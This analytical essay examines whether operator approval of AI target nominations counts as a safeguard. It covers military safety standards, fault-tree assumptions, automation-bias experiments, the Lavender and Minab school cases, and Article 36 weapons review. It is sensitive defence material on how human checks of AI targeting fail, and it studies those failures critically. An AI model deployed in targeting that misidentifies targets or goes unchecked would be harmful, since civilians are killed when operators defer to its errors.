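MIL-STD-882E ranks safeguards by effectiveness. Programmes should first try to eliminate a hazard through design, then reduce it by altering the design, then add engineered features, then add warning devices. Procedures, training, signs and protective equipment come last. For catastrophic and critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on these alone.

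An operator's approval belongs to more than one of these groups. A lock that prevents a weapon's release until someone presses a key is an engineered feature, but it guarantees only that someone pressed the key. Whether that person recognised the drilling truck depends largely on training, procedure and any on-screen warning. A more accurate classifier is a change to the design, so a programme that accepts a worse one because it has an operator replaces a safeguard near the top of the list with one that depends mostly on those at the bottom.

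The standard allows that exchange. Programmes reduce risk within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, and may use a lower-ranked measure when a better one isn't feasible. A stricter classifier would miss some launchers, which may be a good reason to use an operator, but this doesn't show that the operator catches the extra errors a less strict classifier makes.

Programmes must supply that evidence separately. The standard requires them to verify that each safeguard is in place and validate that it is effective. Verification might show that the approval key works and that no weapon can fire without it, while validation should show what share of wrong nominations operators reject. But the standard permits validation by analysis or inspection as well as by testing or demonstration, so a programme could try to satisfy it with a written argument. The Joint Services – Software Safety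 Authorities also want hazard analyses to cover human error as a cause, alongside hardware and software. An assessor who lists the operator as a safeguard should therefore also examine how the operator could fail.

### A fault tree with an assumed operator

Smith, a safety engineer at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, proposed using fault trees to check which control category a piece of software belongs in. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. If the accident requires several independent failures, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Smith presented the method at a 2018 conference as a personal view, not as the policy of the company or the Pentagon.

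Smith sets the probability of software failure to 1, so the software always fails. This follows a convention in the Pentagon's software safety handbook for software with no supporting analysis. Hardware fails once in 10,000 times and operators err once in 1,000. The simplest trees then give these results:

| What must fail | Calculation | Top-event probability | Category Smith assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
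| Software alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Software and an operator | 1 × 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| Software and two hardware safeguards | 1 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 | 1 in 100 million | 2 or 3 |
| Software and three hardware safeguards | 1 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 | 1 in a trillion | 3 |

Smith recommends that programme teams seeking a lower category consider adding hardware controls, operator verification or other design features. A lower category could save money on tasks such as code analysis, although Smith accepts that some systems do not allow an operator to intervene.

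Under the method, software with no evidence behind it gets no credit, while the operator is credited with acting correctly 999 times in 1,000, also without evidence. Because the tree assumes that the software always fails, the probability of the top event is whatever failure rate the analyst chose for the operator. If operators missed 20 per cent of the software's errors, that probability would be 1 in 5, which is in the range where Smith calls for more work to decide between categories 1 and 2. If the analyst assumed that untested operators always fail, as the method does for software, the probability would be 1.

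Smith's assumptions can reasonably be defended. Setting the software's failure probability to 1 shows how much a design depends on the software, without predicting that it will always fail, and the analyst needs some figure for the operator. One failure in 1,000 might be a fair guess for someone who has to press a marked switch when a light comes on, but that is a different task from deciding whether a blurred vehicle is a launcher.

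Another weakness of the tree with one operator is that it treats two closely linked failures as independent. The software fails to display important safety information, and the operator must still take a predetermined action. An operator who never sees the warning has little reason to act, so Smith's multiplication does not hold. The standard defines this type of category 2 software as software whose failure will allow, or fail to prevent, a mishap. By that definition, the top event should have a probability close to 1.

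Smith's trees for category 3 omit the operator, even though the category includes software whose commands a person must complete. Smith notes that the person might complete a command by accident and asks whether that should count as a failure, but then builds the tree from hardware safeguards. The tree that most resembles an operator approving a nomination therefore includes no value for operator error.

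Even on Smith's figures, one operator doesn't reduce the analysis required for software that could kill. A probability of 1 in 1,000 falls in category 2, which has the same index as category 1 for a catastrophic hazard. Adding one hardware safeguard gives 1 in 10 million, which is still category 2. The result reaches category 3 only with a second hardware safeguard, which brings it to 1 in 100 billion. A programme could use the operator alone to avoid code analysis if the worst outcome were critical, but that will rarely be the case for a weapon's classifier.

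Smith also tested the method on a fictitious launching system. With the software and firmware set to fail every time, the probability of an inadvertent launch was about 1 in a million, and Smith placed the system in category 2. An inadvertent launch is one that nobody intended. An operator who approves an attack on a drilling truck does intend the weapon to fire, so the standard may not cover the attack.

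### Whether a wrong engagement is a mishap

MIL-STD-882E deals with mishaps, which it defines as events that result in unintentional death, injury or damage. The truck driver's death is unintentional in the sense that the operator meant to destroy a launcher and would have rejected the nomination if the picture had been clearer. But the operator also meant to hit that vehicle, and the weapon functioned as directed.

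Parts of the text support excluding such attacks. The standard defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an "unplanned event", and an approved attack is planned. It also specifies that mishaps include environmental harm from planned events, a provision that would be unnecessary if planned events already counted.

The reasons to include unintended engagements are stronger. In the definition, "unintentional" describes the death, not the attack. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons also calls for system safety under MIL-STD-882E in keeping with the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, which would make little sense if the standard ignored such engagements. The argument is weaker for decision-support software, which the directive doesn't cover.

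The Pentagon's September 2023 revision of the standard, called Change 1, addresses civilian harm more directly. Hales (2023) reported in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the foreword now includes reducing the risk of civilian harm. A new definition of civilian harm covers civilian deaths and injuries in military operations, whether or not anyone intended them. The standard also lists civilian harm requirements as examples of the requirements a programme must identify and write into its specifications.

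None of the edits that Hales lists changes the definition of a mishap or the software tables. The order for the revision asked for features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch or adjust its explosive yield. The order came under an objective about understanding the civilian environment, while the Pentagon's plan dealt with mistaken identification of targets under a separate objective. Change 1 therefore makes it harder for a programme to ignore a wrong engagement, but doesn't settle whether safety engineers must treat it as a mishap.

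If they don't, a wrong engagement is treated as a performance shortfall. The programme might require the system to classify 95 per cent of vehicles correctly, and testers would check whether it does. No one would have to assign a control category for that failure, rank the safeguards against it or ask the users' representative to concur. A programme manager could meet the accuracy requirement without any official formally accepting the risk to the truck driver.

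A performance requirement has one advantage over the safety matrix, which is that it can set a precise limit for the software and its operators together, such as a wrong-engagement share below 2 per cent. The matrix is too coarse for this. On the numerical scale used earlier, it gives the same high rating to a system that wrongly approves 2 of every 1,000 nominations and one that wrongly approves 200. A programme can use both methods, with a measured limit for the whole system and a named official who accepts the remaining risk. The worst result would be for safety engineers to leave the problem to testers who score only the software.

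GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists Change 1 as the active and current version. A replacement has been under discussion for years. According to Hales, the Pentagon's working group first looked for a commercial standard but rejected the only serious candidate, partly because it gave too little guidance on analysing hardware, software and people together. DeLuca and Vega (2024) then reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical team had found 62 gaps in the existing text. The Air Force would prepare a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, only if the group recommended a revision and the Pentagon's standardization council approved it.

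### British rules

Britain's main rules for military AI avoid the argument over mishaps. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) covers decision-support tools and object-recognition software for surveillance, as well as autonomous systems. Teams must assess the AI's impact on everyone it affects, including civilians and the targets of military action.

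The ministry accepts the reasoning behind a credit, noting that some systems can tolerate a certain number of incorrect outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable. But teams must also set performance targets for the AI components themselves and show, with a level of confidence that matches the risk, that the components meet them. A programme can't leave out the classifier's error rate just because an operator will check the results, though it could set a less demanding target for that reason.

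British teams must analyse how they divide work between people and AI, including what people contribute to safety. The results support the legal review and the safety case, which is the documented argument that a system is safe enough. When AI supports important or risky decisions, a relevant expert should check its output further. For AI that advises an operator, teams should also identify other sources of information, so that they can judge how much the AI influences the operator's decision. These provisions address the danger that an operator merely repeats the machine's judgement, and they do so more directly than MIL-STD-882E. However, the ministry uses "must" only for the analysis, and "should" for the expert's check and the other sources.

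The rules for approving a project give human checks more credit. The required level of approval, which can be as high as a minister, depends on the risk that remains when controls are "in place and working as intended". Suppose a classifier makes 100 wrong nominations in every 1,000 and the operator is supposed to reject them all. If the operator approves 60 of them, an assessor who assumes the control works as intended will leave those 60 out of the risk rating and may send the project to an official who is too junior. An assessor could prevent this by recording a measured miss rate as part of the control's expected performance.

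The ministry gives special attention to AI used to apply force, and teams must refer such projects to its AI policy unit when the ethical risk is high enough. The detailed method for assessing that risk is in the second part of the rules. *Supporting Resources*, a page for defence project teams, lists that part as unavailable to the general public, so outsiders can't check how the method scores an operator's approval.

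British teams can also compare a new system with the one it replaces. If AI takes over a task that people used to do, the team may argue that the risk is no greater than before. For target recognition, that would mean comparing the classifier and its operator with analysts who search the video unaided, a baseline that MIL-STD-882E doesn't offer. The comparison should include the number of attacks as well as the error rate, because operators who attack ten times as often with the same error rate will hit ten times as many wrong targets.

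Britain's Military Aviation Authority has separate guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), on AI that affects an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. It addresses the same temptation to let a safeguard compensate for weak software, but doesn't cover targeting. The guidance recommends designing systems so that less depends on the AI, which resembles Smith's advice, but its main example is a safety monitor, built with conventional techniques, that keeps the whole system's behaviour within limits. For some uncrewed aircraft, it also suggests manual overrides and "kill" switches where the evidence for the AI falls short, though an override resembles a veto more than a confirmation.

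The regulator also warns that testing can't cover every foreseeable condition and is no substitute for careful development. Its earlier notice, the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024), relied on existing safety principles and rigorous trials, and didn't mention monitors or overrides. In a weapon, the equivalent of a conventional monitor might be a simple program that blocks any attack within a set distance of a listed hospital or aid project, regardless of the classifier's output or the operator's approval. It would stop the attack on the drilling truck only if someone had listed the project, but it wouldn't depend on anyone recognising the truck in the video.

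## How many machine errors people catch

Military safety standards leave it to each programme to show that an operator's approval works, which means measuring the operator miss rate, m. Testers can do this by mixing nominations they know to be wrong with valid ones and counting how many of the wrong ones operators approve. Most published experiments measure something slightly different, and the difference can decide whether a system passes.

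### Experiments with aircraft

Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely too much on a machine's advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In a targeting system, automation bias raises m, and algorithm aversion raises r, the share of valid nominations that operators reject.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. They then usually received a recommendation from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so it was wrong in about half the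 rounds.

Participants who received advice changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. That figure can't serve as m, because it includes both people who corrected a mistake and people who abandoned a right answer. The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 right answers in five practice rounds with clear pictures and no time limit, when guessing would have produced 2.5. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to prefer their own guess to the machine's, so deferring to it isn't necessarily a bias.

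The experiment is more informative about who defers. Among people advised by the algorithm, the predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. A short familiarisation course might therefore make operators more deferential than no course, although the researchers compared different people and didn't train anyone.

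Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. During practice, the cadets identified the aircraft correctly 77 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for the civilians.

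The researchers' main test of automation bias used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could find the right answer from the picture. Their statistical model predicted that, when the algorithm's advice was wrong, cadets would switch to the wrong answer 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 per cent) and civilians 18.2 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues also report lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but these are shares of all the easier rounds with an algorithm, including those in which its advice was right.

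#### Why 8.3 per cent is too low

Even the 8.3 per cent figure understates m. It counts cadets who began with the right answer and gave it up, but leaves out those whose first answer was wrong and matched the advice. In a targeting system, both groups would approve the attack.

The practice scores allow a rough correction. If cadets misidentified 23 per cent of aircraft before hearing any advice, and wrong advice changed the answer in another 8 per cent of cases, they would agree with the machine's error about 31 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives about 66 per cent for the civilians. The practice rounds had clear pictures and no time limit, so the true figures could well be higher, unless participants improved as they went along.

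The correction can decide whether a system passes. In the earlier example, with a wrong-nomination rate of 10 per cent and a ceiling of 2 per cent on wrong engagements, the operator could miss at most about 17 per cent of the errors. An assessor who entered a miss rate of 8.3 per cent would pass the system and one who entered 31 per cent would fail it, though both would be relying on results from the same cadets.

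The study doesn't provide a usable estimate of r either. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in about 44 per cent of the cadets' rounds, but the totals appear to include cadets who already had the right answer and so had no reason to change it. The estimate of automation bias is also based on only 20 cases in which cadets switched to a wrong answer.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, but in only 4.6 per cent when they described it as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and the cadets' behaviour is sensible if the description is accurate. But operators will probably assume that any targeting system in service has passed its tests. If the programme accepted a weaker classifier because operators would check it, those operators may trust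 it more than its accuracy justifies.

The reason the cadets did better than the civilians is also unclear. They had more training and knew more about AI, but they also took the survey three years later and may have been more capable to begin with. The researchers suggest that military education helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. They recommend similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers.

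### Radiologists and other civilian checkers

Radiologists who read scans with software do a job much like a targeting operator's. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

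The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 45 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. The radiologists therefore gave a wrong rating in about 55 to 80 per cent of the cases where the machine erred. These percentages are upper limits on m for this task, because the scale has several categories and a radiologist could reject the machine's answer and still choose another wrong one.

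The radiologists saw the machine's answer together with the image, as an operator does when software draws a labelled box round a vehicle. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they received any advice, which may be one reason they resisted it better. But reading a mammogram is also harder than matching an aircraft to a guide, so comparing the two experiments can't show how much the order matters.

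Newer evidence is more favorable to experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks and gave them work in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others tested experts on their own kind of work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on familiar tasks.

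A programme could reasonably cite this pattern in favour of trained operators, who know that a mistake may kill someone. But the pattern doesn't justify assuming a low m, since Dratsch's radiologists were also experts doing familiar work.

#### When a human check helps

The largest comparison of people, machines and the two together is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, as a targeting operator's task does.

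Two of their examples show that the effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better at the task alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. People who were better than the machine seemed to know when to overrule it, but those who were worse overruled it in the wrong places and made its results less accurate.

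By this reasoning, an operator's check is most likely to catch the software's errors when the operator recognises the target better than the software does, perhaps because the operator has a second source of information. Checks are least likely to help if a programme bought the software because analysts were struggling with the same images.

The meta-analysis doesn't provide a value for m, and overall accuracy can be misleading for a weapon. Suppose software makes 100 nominations, 10 of them wrong. An operator rejects seven of the wrong ones but also 15 of the 90 valid ones. The share of correct decisions falls from 90 to 82 per cent, so the operator lowers performance in a comparison like Vaccaro's. But wrong engagements fall from ten to three. A commander might object to losing 15 real targets, while a reviewer concerned with civilian harm could still prefer the system with the operator.

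### Using a laboratory figure as m

None of the published percentages can go straight into an assessment of a real targeting system:

| People and task | How often the machine was wrong | Reported result | Could it be m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 adults identifying aircraft | About half the time | 23% of answers changed | No. It mixes good changes with bad ones |
| 702 young civilians identifying aircraft | About half the time | 18.2% switched to a wrong answer | No. It omits people who were wrong from the start (about 66% with them) |
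| 236 cadets identifying aircraft | About half the time | 8.3% switched to a wrong answer | No, for the same reason (about 31% with them) |
| 27 radiologists rating mammograms | 12 of 40 cases | 55–80% gave a wrong rating when the machine was wrong | Only as an upper limit, and only for that task |

An assessor could still use the corrected figures to test a claim. A programme that assumes its operators miss one error in 1,000, as in Smith's fault trees, should explain why they will miss errors hundreds of times less often than West Point cadets who could see enough of each aircraft to identify it.

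Field conditions may raise m. The machines in these experiments were often wrong, and people may check less carefully when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Poor imagery may also raise m. In the nine-country experiment, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch to the algorithm's answer in the harder rounds, and the main analysis of the cadets left those rounds out.

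Fatigue is harder to reproduce in a 12-minute survey. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts pointed to approaching enemies, snipers reported seeing them, and a machine-gun team confirmed the sighting. Ramos authorised the attack, which hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. No AI was involved, and the additional human confirmations didn't expose the mistake.

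Some differences favour the operator in the field. A targeting analyst may have several minutes, while the cadets had seconds, and may be able to request a new image or call someone who knows the area. Only a trial with the real screen, time limit and sources can show which influences are stronger.

### Lavender and the Israeli reply

Reports from wars describe operators under real pressure, but rarely include all the figures needed to calculate a miss rate. The best-known figures concern Lavender, the Israeli system that rates residents of Gaza. According to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to *+972 Magazine*, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of the system's selections and found that about 90 per cent were correct. The military then approved wide use of the system's lists. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target.

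The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its procedures require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's directives.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the report that operators had only seconds to review each name. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they call it "likely incorrect" and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If they are right, the main problem was the threshold for nominating someone, and longer reviews might not have changed much.

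Both sides agree that a database helps analysts select people. The error rate, the 20 seconds and the thoroughness of the checks are still claims by one side or the other.

None of the figures in the magazine's report would be m, even if they were all correct. The 10 per cent error is a wrong-nomination rate, or e, because staff were scoring the system's selections. In the reported twenty seconds, an operator might catch many errors or none, depending on what the screen shows. If operators checked only that the target was male, as reported, they would have approved every wrongly selected man, but nobody measured this. The Israeli reply doesn't give m either, since a duty to examine each target doesn't show how many wrong ones the analysts rejected.

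Checking a name also does not catch later errors, such as a mistake about where the person is. In a question-and-answer document about four Israeli digital tools, Human Rights Watch (2024) raised the issue of whether mobile phone location data is accurate enough for strikes.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The attack killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren, according to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Other counts are as high as 175.

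The physical evidence points to the United States. Just Security describes missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile and video of a Tomahawk striking the neighboring Iranian naval facility on the same date. The United States is the only country in the conflict known to operate Tomahawks. But when the Associated Press (2026) reviewed the case in July, the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released its investigation's findings. As of late October, the Pentagon still had not published its inquiry.

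Most of what is publicly known about the cause therefore comes from leaks. Several news organisations reported a preliminary US finding that the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data was out of date. The military had once classified the building as part of a naval facility. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, summarised by The Decoder, reported that an intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but that nobody involved in the strike saw the note because the computer systems weren't connected. Three sources gave CNN a more damaging account, relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They alleged that the software for developing targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency".

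#### Whether AI nominated the school

Reports on whether AI caused the misidentification have changed over time. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. It also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with the Maven targeting system to identify points of interest but didn't directly create targets. The internal report reportedly attributed the misidentification to human error, not the technology. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, questions that distinction because targeting software shapes the information people receive.

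Later reports gave AI a larger role. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review, who listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated satellite imagery and staff cuts. That summary comes from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter with a headline stronger than anything the Pentagon has said publicly. By October, Bloomberg had also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This is a serious press report, but the US government has not confirmed that AI nominated the school.

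The word "recommended" could also cover different events. Maven might have misclassified a school as a military building in recent imagery. Or it might have retrieved an old entry from a target database and ranked it highly, in which case the image classifier may have made no mistake. The nomination was wrong either way, but a more accurate classifier would have helped only in the first case.

A person probably approved the strike at Minab. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign, stated as a general rule that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision at Minab. Neither statement describes what the approver looked at. Democratic members of Congress asked in March whether a human had verified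 the target's accuracy, according to Common Dreams.

The approver's information probably mattered more than the approver's attentiveness. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school, but reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to suspect a mistake, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. To catch it, someone had to compare current images with older ones. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the first images and intelligence a targeter receives are "just the start" of the work. If an operator checks a nomination only against the record that produced it, m for errors in that record will be close to 100 per cent, even if the operator has an hour to look.

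The strike isn't enough to estimate m in general, because nobody outside the military knows how many wrong nominations operators rejected. They would have missed 1 per cent of the wrong nominations if they had rejected 99 others and approved only this one, but 100 per cent if this was the only one they saw.

A successful check also doesn't show how often people catch machine errors. In an interview with Democracy Now!, the AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf described a language model that confused an Arabic word for "payment" with "payload", which put people on a targeting list. Someone caught the mistake. The case shows that people can stop such errors, and perhaps that a mistranslation is easy to find when a reader of Arabic checks the original.

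US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A tool that compares each target with recent satellite images could catch an error like the one at Minab, but one that searches the same outdated database would probably repeat it. The military would also need to remeasure any miss rate from before the change, since operators now work with different information.

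### What witnesses told Congress

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports witnesses' warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. They were concerned that AI is doing more of the work of identifying and recommending targets while leaving people less time to intervene.

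The military's own figures confirm the increase in speed. In May, Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon's AI tools had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, 20 people in one US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000.

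Neither the warning nor the speed figures can be used as the value of m. A process can shrink from weeks to hours because software gathers files that analysts used to collect by hand, while the person who approves the strike has as much time as before. It can also shrink because fewer people look at each target, and one of the people removed might have been the analyst who remembered that the building had become a school. To tell these cases apart, an assessor would need to know how long the approver spends on each nomination, which earlier checks the software replaced, and how many errors those checks used to catch.

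## What a legal reviewer may count

A legal reviewer has to form an opinion on a weapon before forces use it, often without good figures on how many wrong nominations its operators will catch. The main treaty rule on these reviews is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When a member state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, the state must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances".

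More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but few seem to carry out the reviews. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to do so. The United States and Israel have not joined but review new weapons anyway. The US government does this as policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states consistently follow them as law. Buchan argues that every state has a narrower duty to check a weapon against the law of war before fielding it, because all states must ensure respect for that law.

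A state that buys a weapon must also make its own assessment rather than rely on the seller's. This matters for crediting operator confirmation because the seller may have measured the operator miss rate with its own staff, who know the software better than the buyer's operators will.

### Rules without an error rate

Three rules in the protocol apply most directly to a classifier and its operator. Article 51 bans any means or method of warfare that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is a military objective. Articles 50 and 52 require attackers, when in doubt, to presume that a person is a civilian and that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is not serving the enemy's military action.

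None of these rules states a numerical error rate. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recounts that the negotiators rejected a draft under which attackers "shall ensure" that their targets were military, because they thought an absolute duty unrealistic. They chose a duty to do what is feasible, meaning what is practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. An attacker who checks carefully and still makes a mistake has not necessarily broken the rule.

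States also disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack. Sari collects their positions, along with that of a commentary from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war:

| Source | Certainty needed before an attack |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | Even slight doubt calls for more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty that the target is a military objective |
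| Norway | The target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation |

These standards apply to each attack, so a reviewer can't simply use one as the upper limit for the wrong-engagement share. If every attack only just met Norway's standard, almost half could hit something other than a lawful target. Sari doubts that any fixed threshold is right and favours a standard that varies with the military advantage and the danger of misidentification.

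An operator's approval can still decide whether a nomination meets one of these standards. In the earlier drone survey, where launchers were rare, a vehicle labelled a launcher had only a 31 per cent chance of being one. Suppose an operator approves 95 per cent of the valid nominations and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. An approved vehicle then has a 68 per cent chance of being a launcher, which meets Norway's standard. If the operator approves 80 per cent of the wrong ones, the chance is only 35 per cent, and a commander with no other information should not attack.

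### The weapon in use or the device alone

A reviewer may count the errors that operator confirmation stops if the review covers the weapon in its normal or expected use, because the operator and the procedure are part of that use. If the review covers the device's own capacity to distinguish lawful targets from civilians, the classifier has to pass without that help.

The ICRC's guidance supports the expected-use view. Lawand (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, holds that a reviewer can't assess a weapon separately from how forces will use it. Lawand extends the review to military doctrine, rules of engagement and operating procedures, and cites a Norwegian directive as an example. An instruction to compare the video with a radar image before approving an attack is an operating procedure in this sense. Wolf reasons similarly, judging targeting software together with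 its operators. The treaty's wording also supports this view, since Article 36 refers to a weapon's "employment".

Defenders of the device-only view are harder to find. Sari, Wolf and Buchan don't defend it, and the nearest thing to it is a definition in US military rules. A 1979 Army regulation quoted by Buchan limits a "weapons system" to the weapon and the components that directly injure people or damage property. Lawand quotes a similar definition proposed by a Pentagon working group. An operator is not a component of that kind, but neither is a classifier, which causes harm only through the missile. Read literally, the definition would limit the review to components such as the warhead, leaving no error rate to assess.

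The Netherlands and Switzerland avoid this result by treating a targeting sensor as part of a missile system if the system depends on it. A reviewer could apply their approach to sensors and software but not to people, which would give a workable device-only test.

The ban on weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate" gives such a test some legal support, because a weapon's nature arguably doesn't depend on who is using it. But the ban fits a misleading classifier poorly. If an operator approves a wrong nomination and the missile destroys a well-drilling truck, the missile has still gone where the operator sent it. Because it *can* be directed at a specific military objective, it passes on a narrow reading however bad the classifier is, and the programme needs no credit for operator confirmation. Wolf makes the rule more demanding by asking how many wrong nominations remain after the operators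 have checked them.

The best argument for the device-only view is practical. A perfect operator would stop every wrong nomination, so a reviewer who is free to assume one can pass any classifier, even one that is wrong 69 times in 100. Procedures are also easier to change than hardware, so a reviewer may be persuaded by a careful one-minute check that operators may stop doing in the first week of a war.

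The expected-use view can answer the first of these worries because it depends on how operators will probably behave. If operators in realistic trials approve 60 of every 100 wrong nominations, careless approval is part of the expected use, and the reviewer may count only the 40 they reject. A programme can't dismiss those approvals as misuse, even though Lawand, following the ICRC commentary, accepts that a state need not foresee every possible misuse of a weapon.

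It is less settled how far a review should cover procedures. Buchan's definition of a method of warfare is narrower than Lawand's. It covers general ways of using a weapon, such as high-altitude bombing or drone swarm attacks, but not the specific tactics and procedures of troops. On that definition, the time an operator spends on each nomination is probably not a method that needs its own review. But Buchan also wants reviewers to examine a weapon's normal or expected use, and when that use includes confirmation, they can hardly do so without looking at how operators confirm attacks.

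The expected-use view therefore fits both the treaty and the ICRC guide better, and a reviewer who adopts it may count the operator's confirmation. The classifier's own figures still matter because Lawand's list of evidence a reviewer should consider includes the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism. A single error rate for the software and operators together would not provide that evidence.

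### Which parts of verification an operator performs

A reviewer who counts the operator also has to know what the operator contributes. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four parts. The analysis concerns autonomous weapons, which attack without anyone approving the individual target, but the division can also apply to an operator who confirms nominations, because the duty is the same in any attack. The table applies the four parts to a suspected launcher and adds the stage at which NATO's process for planned attacks mainly deals with each one.

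| Part of verification | Question about the vehicle | Main stage in NATO's process |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | What do sensors and other sources show? | Staff find the vehicle and build a file on it |
| Reliability assessment | How far can anyone trust that information? | Quality control of the file |
| Legal characterization | Is a vehicle like this a lawful target? | Validation of the target, with legal advice |
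| Individuation | Is this the vehicle that the earlier steps were about? | Positive identification just before the attack |

NATO divides this work among several teams. A system that sends nominations straight from a classifier to a person with an approval key may leave much of the work to that person and the software.

When gathering information, an operator adds little by watching the video that the classifier has already analysed, but a good deal by ordering a radar image or asking whether an aid agency is working nearby. Denmark's military manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another, and a labelled video is only one type, however many people watch it.

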